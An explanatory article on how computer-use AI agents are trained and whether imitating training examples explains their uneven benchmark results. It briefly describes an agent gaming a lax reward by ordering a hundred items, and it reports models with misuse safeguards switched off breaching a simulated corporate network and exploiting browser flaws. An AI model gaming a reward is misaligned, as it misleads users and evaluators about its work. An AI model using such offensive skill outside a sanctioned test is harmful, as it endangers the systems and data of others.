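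Because the reward depends on the result, the agent can find its own method. If every person in the recordings fills a spreadsheet cell by cell, imitation will teach the agent to do the same. In reinforcement learning, the agent may instead write a script that fills the whole column. If the script works, that attempt earns the reward and the agent becomes more likely to write scripts, even if no demonstration contained one. But the agent has to try a script at least once, and it is only likely to do so because it learned to write code elsewhere.

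For the same reason, reinforcement learning works badly when the agent rarely succeeds at first. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 50 attempts at a task has only about a 5% chance of including a success, and with a simple pass-or-fail reward the agent learns nothing from the other 95% of batches. If training on demonstrations first raises its success rate to 10%, nearly every batch will include at least one success.

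The reward also has to measure what the user wants. Fulford gave the example of an agent that is asked to buy something and orders a hundred different options to make sure the user is satisfied. A scoring program that checked only whether the right item was among the orders would give this behavior full marks, and training would reinforce it.

### OpenAI's account of its own agents

OpenAI trained Operator first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. Besides the recordings by human trainers, OpenAI used public data, mostly from standard machine learning datasets and web crawls. Reinforcement learning also taught the model to adapt to unexpected events, which copying demonstrations teaches poorly.

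The team said it trained ChatGPT agent with the same reinforcement learning technique that OpenAI had used for o1, its first reasoning model. The reward depended on efficiency as well as correctness, so training discouraged the agent from opening the slow visual browser when the text browser was enough. Chu compared the process to locking the model in a room with the tools and letting it experiment.

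OpenAI let the model choose which tools to use, but the team chose the tasks it trained on. Fulford said they had specifically trained it to write long research reports, make bookings and purchases, and create slide decks, and had spent a lot of effort on spreadsheets and data analysis. The model may also have learned from demonstrations at an earlier stage, as Operator did.

Sun found it "pretty magical" that the same algorithm had worked for reasoning, then deep research, then computer use. Fulford thought the team could take the method much further but would probably need other things too.

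### OpenCUA and UI-TARS-2

OpenCUA, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators published in 2025, is an example of imitation learning. People performed about 22,600 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, using more than 200 applications and websites, while a background program recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard. The researchers reduced the recordings to short lists of actions and had a language model write out the reasoning behind each step. This reasoning included descriptions of any mistakes the person had made, so the model being trained also saw examples of noticing and correcting errors.

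An OpenCUA model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 34.8% on OSWorld-Verified, and a later one with 72 billion scored 45.0%. Scores rose as the researchers trained the models on more recordings.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, relied much more on reinforcement learning for UI-TARS-2, which it described in September 2025. The agent practised tasks that took many steps, in environments that included a file system and a terminal as well as a screen. It scored 47.5% on OSWorld, compared with 42.5% for its predecessor, UI-TARS-1.5. On 15 browser games, where quick reactions matter, it reached about 60% of the human level.

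ByteDance combined the two methods. It trained the model in rounds and used good attempts from each round as examples for the model to imitate in the next, so a growing share of the demonstrations came from the agent itself.

The scores don't show which method is better, because the two systems started from different models and the companies and universities behind them had very different resources. Both scores are far below the best of 2026.

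### RecreationWorld

People can record only a limited number of tasks, and someone has to write a scoring program for each one. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba, describes a way to generate both tasks and scoring programs in large numbers. The agent receives a working application, which it can click through without limit, and has to write its own code for a copy.

With a currency converter, for instance, the agent might type 100, see 85.00, and infer the exchange rate. It would then have to try other amounts to learn how the program rounds, and type a letter to see how it handles invalid input. After writing some code, the agent runs its own version and compares it with the original. If a button is in the wrong place, it edits the code and checks again.

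The agent's copy is scored against the original application. A generator operates the original, records what happens and turns the results into hidden tests, such as "after typing 250, the result field reads 212.50". Some tests read text and button states directly, and others check the layout and colours in an image. A copy that doesn't start scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of tests it passes, whatever programming language or design the agent used.

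The Alibaba researchers took open-source applications from GitHub and ran them on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. The model Qwen3.8-Max then attempted tasks in these applications. Each attempt ran on its own isolated machine and could last up to 20 hours. The researchers kept 7,000 high-scoring attempts from each platform, or 35,000 in total, and trained two other models, Qwen3.7-Plus and a version of Qwen-Flash, to imitate those attempts.

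The final step was still imitation learning, although no person gave demonstrations. The reward was used only to choose which attempts to imitate. This is simpler than full reinforcement learning, but the two trained models didn't practise in situations created by their own mistakes, so Ross and Bagnell's problem can still arise. Long recordings of an agent finding and fixing faults in its own program probably reduce this problem.

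During training, the researchers tested both models on five benchmarks that don't involve copying applications. Three cover coding, and the other two, OSWorld 2.0 and WeaveBench, cover computer use. Both models ended with higher scores on all five than at their first measured checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), and the largest gain was 17.9 percentage points. The models also checked more often how their programs looked on the screen.

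These gains suggest that the skill carries over to other work, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary. They ran each task only once per checkpoint, and the scores sometimes fell before rising again. They also compared the model only with its own earlier checkpoint, which can't show how much of the gain came from copying applications and how much came from learning from Qwen3.8-Max, which might have helped with other tasks too.

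For evaluation, the researchers made a separate set of 250 applications, 50 for each platform, and removed duplicates of the evaluation tasks from the training data. People reviewed every hidden test, and the original application had to pass it. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of ten models, at 58.1%, but it passed all the tests of text and behaviour on only seven of the 250 applications (2.8%). The models copied the fixed parts of a screen better than interactions and calculated results. In the currency converter, for example, a model might get the boxes and labels right but the rounding wrong.

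The work mixes clicking and coding far more than most tests do. Claude Opus 4.8 made a median of 282.5 tool calls per task and switched between operating the screen and editing code about nine times per 100 calls. On WeaveBench, which also allows both, it switched less than twice per 100 calls.

### Where the tasks come from

Open-source applications are free to copy and easy to reset, but they include few of the systems offices depend on. A developer who wants an agent to practise shopping or answering email needs something like Amazon or Gmail. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that start-ups were building copies of such websites for AI companies to train agents on. An agent can place a thousand orders on a copy without making a real purchase, and the developer can move a button or add an error message to make the task harder. The copy will still leave out much of the original,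 including the measures real sites use to block agents.

An online shop is relatively easy to copy because anyone can look at the real one. Contract software and hospital record systems require company logins, and the rules for using them may exist only in internal documents, so OpenAI has good reason to work with Ironclad instead of imitating its product from outside.

WIRED reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. According to WIRED, OpenAI wanted these samples to evaluate its agents by comparing their work with people's, much as the Remote Labor Index does. The report is not evidence that OpenAI trained its models on the contractors' files.

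The same task shouldn't be used for both training and evaluation. If an agent has practised on the £60,000 contract, a good score on that contract may only mean that it remembers which approver to choose. A fair test would use a different contract, and preferably a company with different rules. The Ironclad project supplies tasks for both training and evaluation, so the value of its scores depends on how well OpenAI keeps the two sets apart. Even with separate tasks, a high score would be better evidence of the agent's skill with Ironclad's software than with a rival's, because the agent would have practised with Ironclad's menus and forms.

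### What the laboratories keep private

OpenAI describes Operator's training in two paragraphs of its system card. It doesn't disclose how many demonstrations the trainers recorded, which websites or programs they used, or how many attempts the model made during reinforcement learning. For ChatGPT agent, Chu's "thousands of VMs, maybe" is one of the few figures OpenAI has given for the scale of the training. The tasks and the scoring programs are also private, although they determine what an agent learns to do, including any ways it learns to score well without doing the task properly.

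OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by the EU's AI Act, states that Astra is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model. OpenAI had said in its developer guide that models after GPT-5.4 would build on that model's computer-use training. If both statements are right, OpenAI presumably trained Astra as a new model but reused tasks, data or methods from the GPT-5.4 work.

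In the European Commission's template for these summaries, companies report types of data and broad size ranges. They can complete it without listing any practice tasks or saying how much of the training involved operating a computer. Alibaba's researchers reported where their applications came from, how many attempts they kept and which model produced those attempts. Nobody outside OpenAI can make a similar count for Astra or check how closely its practice tasks resembled those in OSWorld 2.0.

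## Does imitation of training examples explain the uneven results?

Agents often succeed at one task and fail at another that a person would find no harder. *ChatGPT's new AI agent can browse the web and create PowerPoint slideshows* (Edwards, 2025), published by Ars Technica on the day ChatGPT agent launched, gives a common explanation. Edwards expected the agent's success to "vary wildly depending on the situation" because he saw the model as "a complex master imitator" rather than a complete problem-solving intelligence. He had not yet used the agent himself.

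His argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI trained the agent on examples of people and programs using computers and tools.
2. The agent works by reproducing what was in those examples, with some flexibility in combining them.
3. Tasks outside the examples will therefore probably stay difficult.
4. Users bring tasks of both kinds, so the results vary.

The second step is doubtful because OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, which can teach an agent methods that no example contains. The third step could still be right, since an agent that learns from its own attempts may also struggle in programs it hasn't practised in. Edwards's prediction about unfamiliar tasks may therefore be correct even if "imitator" is the wrong word for such an agent.

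Edwards was concerned with distribution shifts that come from outside the agent, such as a new kind of task, an unfamiliar application or a redesigned page, though an agent's own mistakes can also cause a shift.

Edwards's explanation can support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that agents complete a larger share of familiar tasks than of equally hard unfamiliar ones. The strong claim is that they complete almost none of the unfamiliar tasks, however well they do on familiar ones. An agent that completed 80% of familiar tasks and 55% of equally hard unfamiliar ones would confirm the weak claim and refute the strong one. Edwards wrote only that unfamiliar tasks would likely be difficult, but he illustrated this with a test that the agent failed completely. The evidence published since then supports the weak claim and counts against the strong one.

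### The simulated online retailer

Edwards took his example from OpenAI's security tests of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI built a simulated network like that of a small online retailer, and the agent had to get from one machine to sensitive data stored elsewhere in the network. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each of three conditions. In one, the agent received only the goal and a login key. In another, it also received a rough plan, and in the third, partly finished code for solving the task.

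ChatGPT agent never reached the data on its own or when given the plan. When given the partial code, it succeeded with high accuracy, as did o3 and o4-mini, two earlier OpenAI models. Edwards reported the failures but not the success.

He concluded that the agent had trouble with complex problems unlike its training examples. OpenAI reported only the outcomes and did not attribute them to the training data.

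With the rough plan, the agent got further but still stopped well short of the data, which suggests that it couldn't carry out some of the individual steps. Edwards thought the problem was chaining many steps together in a new way, but the plan already outlined how to reach the goal. The partial code may have helped by supplying the steps the agent couldn't carry out, by giving it an example to follow, or by making the task shorter, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

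OpenAI also ran a smaller, two-machine scenario that it designed to be easier and compared to a skills exercise. ChatGPT agent failed that one too, with and without hints. Security exercises like this are common on the web, so the model's training data probably included descriptions of many of them, which would make this a failure at a fairly familiar kind of task.

### Zero Energy, a harder network

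On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far, in every completed run without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin (2026) gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
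|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to a single run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Nobody defended the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design.

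Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weak path for models to find, so they can't have learned a ready-made solution to it. AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its networks before. This is hard to describe as copying, unless copying includes applying a general method of investigation to a new case.

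Even so, the comparison with 2025 doesn't settle whether Edwards was right. OpenAI may have trained its newer models on many simulated networks. This type of task would then have been familiar to Astra but not to ChatGPT agent, and Edwards's explanation would fit both Astra's success and the earlier failure. The two tests also used different models, networks and amounts of computing.

Anyone who calls every failed task unfamiliar and every completed task familiar can use imitation to explain any result, but can't predict one. To test the imitation explanation, researchers have to decide which tasks are familiar before the agent attempts them.

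### The same task in a different app

A fair test would vary how familiar a task is while keeping its difficulty the same. For example, researchers could train an agent on one of two accounting programs that people find equally easy, then have it file the same invoice in both.

Researchers can sort tasks this way if they know what the agent trained on. *DigiData* (2025) describes training data for phone agents and a test of 309 goals in 37 Android apps. The researchers grouped the apps as seen, familiar or novel, and only the seen apps were in the training data. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models, whose training data is private.

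*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) came close to a fair test for these models. The researchers started with the 11 apps in AndroidWorld, a public test on which developers had tuned several of the agents, and added 41 apps with the same functions. They changed the app but kept the goal and the condition for success the same. For example, "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM" requires an active alarm at that time, whichever clock app the agent is given. About half of the 100 tasks came from AndroidWorld, and the researchers wrote the rest.

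| Agent and tasks | Original apps | New apps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 agents, all tasks | 38.7% | 27.3% | −11.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AndroidWorld tasks | 81.1% | 52.1% | −29.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, newly written tasks | 79.0% | 58.9% | −20.1 |
| GPT-5.1, AndroidWorld tasks | 60.4% | 41.8% | −18.6 |
| GPT-5.1, newly written tasks | 66.6% | 47.8% | −18.8 |
| UI Voyager-4B, AndroidWorld tasks | 53.9% | 28.6% | −25.3 |
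| UI Voyager-4B, newly written tasks | 23.2% | 19.1% | −4.1 |

All 13 agents in the study did worse in the new apps, on both groups of tasks. The 11 agents included in the average kept about 70% of their success rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed more than half of the tasks.

UI Voyager-4B, a small model trained to operate screens, comes closest to Edwards's imitator. In the original apps, it completed 53.9% of AndroidWorld's tasks but only 23.2% of the newly written ones. The two groups of tasks were about equally hard for the agents overall, which averaged 46.0% and 45.2% in those apps. One would expect this gap from a model tuned on AndroidWorld's own tasks.

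Tran and colleagues also tested whether the agents lacked a plan by giving five of them a list of intermediate goals that applied to any app with the right function. The list raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five. Where it helped, it helped more in the original apps than in the new ones, although that difference is uncertain. The agents seem to have known roughly what to do but had trouble finding or using the controls.

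The study didn't hold difficulty fully constant. A person checked that each task was possible in each app, but some new apps may need more steps or have more confusing menus, so people might do worse in them too. The agents' success varied widely among the new apps. The researchers also don't know which apps were in the commercial models' training data, so some of the "new" apps may have been familiar. The 11.4-point drop therefore measures the overall effect of changing the app, and unfamiliarity probably explains only part of it.

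### Practice in unfamiliar programs

Another approach is to keep the tasks the same and make the agent more familiar with the programs. *SEAgent* (2025) describes a system in which an agent practises in new software without human demonstrations. The researchers applied it to ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 and measured the model's success before and after practice. They believe its original training had already targeted OSWorld, whereas the scientific programs were new to it.

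| Program | Before practice | After practice | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Impress (OSWorld) | 19.2% | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| LibreOffice Writer (OSWorld) | 33.0% | 35.7% | 2.6 |
| GIMP (OSWorld) | 51.5% | 56.9% | 5.4 |
| ChimeraX (molecular structures) | 12.4% | 23.5% | 11.0 |
| GRASS GIS (maps) | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6 |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 11.6% | 21.3% | 9.7 |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 4.9% | 11.5% | 6.7 |

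The agent gained more in every scientific program than in any OSWorld program, as the weak claim predicts. But it remained far worse at the scientific programs even after practice. Its average on them rose from about 7% to 17%, while its average on the three OSWorld programs was already 35% before practice. Longer practice might have narrowed the gap further. Scientific software may also be harder, both for agents and for people who aren't scientists.

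### Other operating systems

Human scores can help show whether an agent fails because tasks are hard or because they are unfamiliar. If people do equally well on two systems and an agent does much worse on one, the tasks there probably aren't harder in general. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 300 tasks on Windows, Linux, macOS, Android, iOS and the web, including some that combined a desktop with a phone.

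Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average of the models, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all did better than people on Linux, but the best model scores were 54.2% on macOS and 41.7% on iOS, where people scored about 80% and 75%. People did about as well on those two systems as they did overall, so harder tasks are unlikely to explain the gaps of 26 and 34 points.

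Less training on Apple's systems is a plausible cause. In an earlier test, some strong agents completed none of the macOS tasks, which *OS-Symphony* (2026) attributes to training mainly on Linux or Windows. But the paper's own harness, running the existing model GPT-5-Mini, completed 46.03% of the tasks. This suggests that some of the difficulty came from how harnesses used their models rather than from gaps in the models' training.

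The physical form of the interface may matter on a phone, where choosing a date can mean turning a small wheel on the screen. It can't explain the gap on macOS, because people use a mouse and keyboard there, as they do on Linux. The test also uses a different program on each system to carry out the model's clicks, which could contribute to the uneven results.

OS-Omni also counts against the strong claim. For 180 of the tasks, Shen and colleagues built their own applications, including a shop, a bank and a spreadsheet program. Claude Opus 5.5 must have completed at least about 40% of these tasks to reach its average. The exact programs were new, although they resemble common ones, and the model's training would have covered what a shopping basket is for.

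*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) tests an agent on tasks further from ordinary office work. Its researchers entered four competitions in embodied AI, the field that deals with robots and other agents in physical space. They built a new program for each competition and had one unchanged agent operate all four with a mouse and keyboard, using Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The paper presents the results as "sparks of evidence" that skills from ordinary software carry over. The agent's input included instructions for each program, so it didn't have to work out the controls from scratch.

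### Altered layouts, wording and starting points

Sometimes the program is familiar but looks different. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find the right element on the screen for 390 steps from web tasks, then changed the pages or the wording of the instruction. The models were small (7 billion parameters each), so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

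New styles and a different order of buttons lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 points. Shrinking the page to 70% of its normal size lowered it by 3 to 8 points. Accuracy fell most, by 27 to 56 points, when the instruction described an element by its position, such as "the button above Email", instead of naming it.

UI-TARS-1.5 scored about 91% at finding screen elements when they were named directly, but 35% when they were described by position. Qwen2.5-VL, the general model it was built on, scored 45% with positions, so extensive extra training on screens had made UI-TARS-1.5 better at finding named elements but worse at finding elements by position. Imitation would produce this result if most of its training examples named the element. But finding a button by its position also takes an extra step of reasoning, so the drop from 91% to 35% may partly reflect a harder task rather than a less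 familiar one.

The small average changes also hide some instability in individual answers. When the researchers changed the style of a page and described the element by its position, about a fifth of the models' answers switched between right and wrong. The switches were split almost evenly between the two directions, so the average barely changed. If the models had only been doing worse on unfamiliar pages, most of the switches would have been from right to wrong.

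An agent may also have to take over a half-finished job. *WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in ten common desktop and web applications that were already partly configured or in an unusual state, and the agents did substantially worse than from the normal starting point. Knowing an application therefore didn't guarantee that an agent could pick up a task in the middle. Part of the drop may come from extra work, though, because the agent may have to undo someone else's settings first.

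### New games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent handles new situations. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models.

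| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote short notes for itself on where objects were, how they moved and what it planned to do next. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote small programs for individual games, such as one that solved a maze and another that predicted how patrols would move.

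These scores are strong evidence against the claim that agents can only repeat their training examples, because such an agent should fail at games with unknown rules. The evidence is less conclusive because some of the games are public. OpenAI could have trained Astra on those or on similar games, which would have taught it how to explore a game of this type. OpenAI has stated that the harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover the training data.

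ARC Prize itself doesn't consider Astra's result proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect. A company's expense system is messier, and colleagues can change the rules while the agent is working.

### Old and recent software flaws

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated because Astra may have read about the older flaws in training. It therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws from June to August 2026, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on this version.

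The 61-point drop may overstate the effect of familiarity, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. OpenAI warns that some of the recent flaws may not allow the required kind of attack, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, partly because of a limit on the number of turns. With similar settings and less interference from limits, it scored 11.5%.

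The remaining 39.0% also needs explaining. Astra had little or no chance to read about these flaws in training, yet its success rate was more than three times Sol's higher score. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. No training example could have described them, though many would have described similar flaws.

OpenAI also ran another new test at the same time, SRE-Bench, in which the model has to work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra completed 88.0% of those tasks in one attempt. OpenAI considers both tests new to the model, but the scores differ by 49 points, so novelty alone does not predict the result well.

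### Other causes of failure

Unfamiliarity is one of several reasons an agent may fail, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, more practice won't help if a site blocks agents, nor will a clearer request if the agent can't see a button.

The effects of task length and unfamiliarity are hard to separate, because a longer task gives errors more chances to add up and is also more likely to include something new. Length matters, but it doesn't set a fixed limit. On OSWorld 2.0, four of the models tested finished none of the longest tasks. But Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, even though it usually worked for many hours, and the models tested on freelance projects in mid-2026 did no worse on long projects than on short ones.

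Agents can fail at even the most familiar tasks because they have trouble perceiving what is on the screen. Operator couldn't accurately copy 60 letters from a screen, although few things are more common in a language model's training than letters. ChatGPT agent had trouble with pop-up calendars even though OpenAI had specifically trained it to make bookings, which usually involve choosing a date. If it worked by imitating training examples, it should have been good at this. Small targets and calendars that change after every click are more likely to have caused the trouble than a lack of examples.

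Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found with GPT-5 that unclear instructions can have a larger effect than a changed screen. In some failures, the instructions had two possible meanings and GPT-5 reasonably chose the wrong one, which could be mistaken for not knowing the programs.

An agent that is denied access to a website will fail there regardless of its skill. Amazon blocks some agents from its shop, for example, even though the shop is probably among the websites most familiar to any model.

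Changing the harness made the clearest difference. On ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort, Astra gained 36 points when the harness preserved its reasoning, with the same model and games. Most of the failures under the standard harness disappeared once Astra could keep track of what it had already worked out. The games were equally familiar to it in both harnesses, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failures that disappeared.
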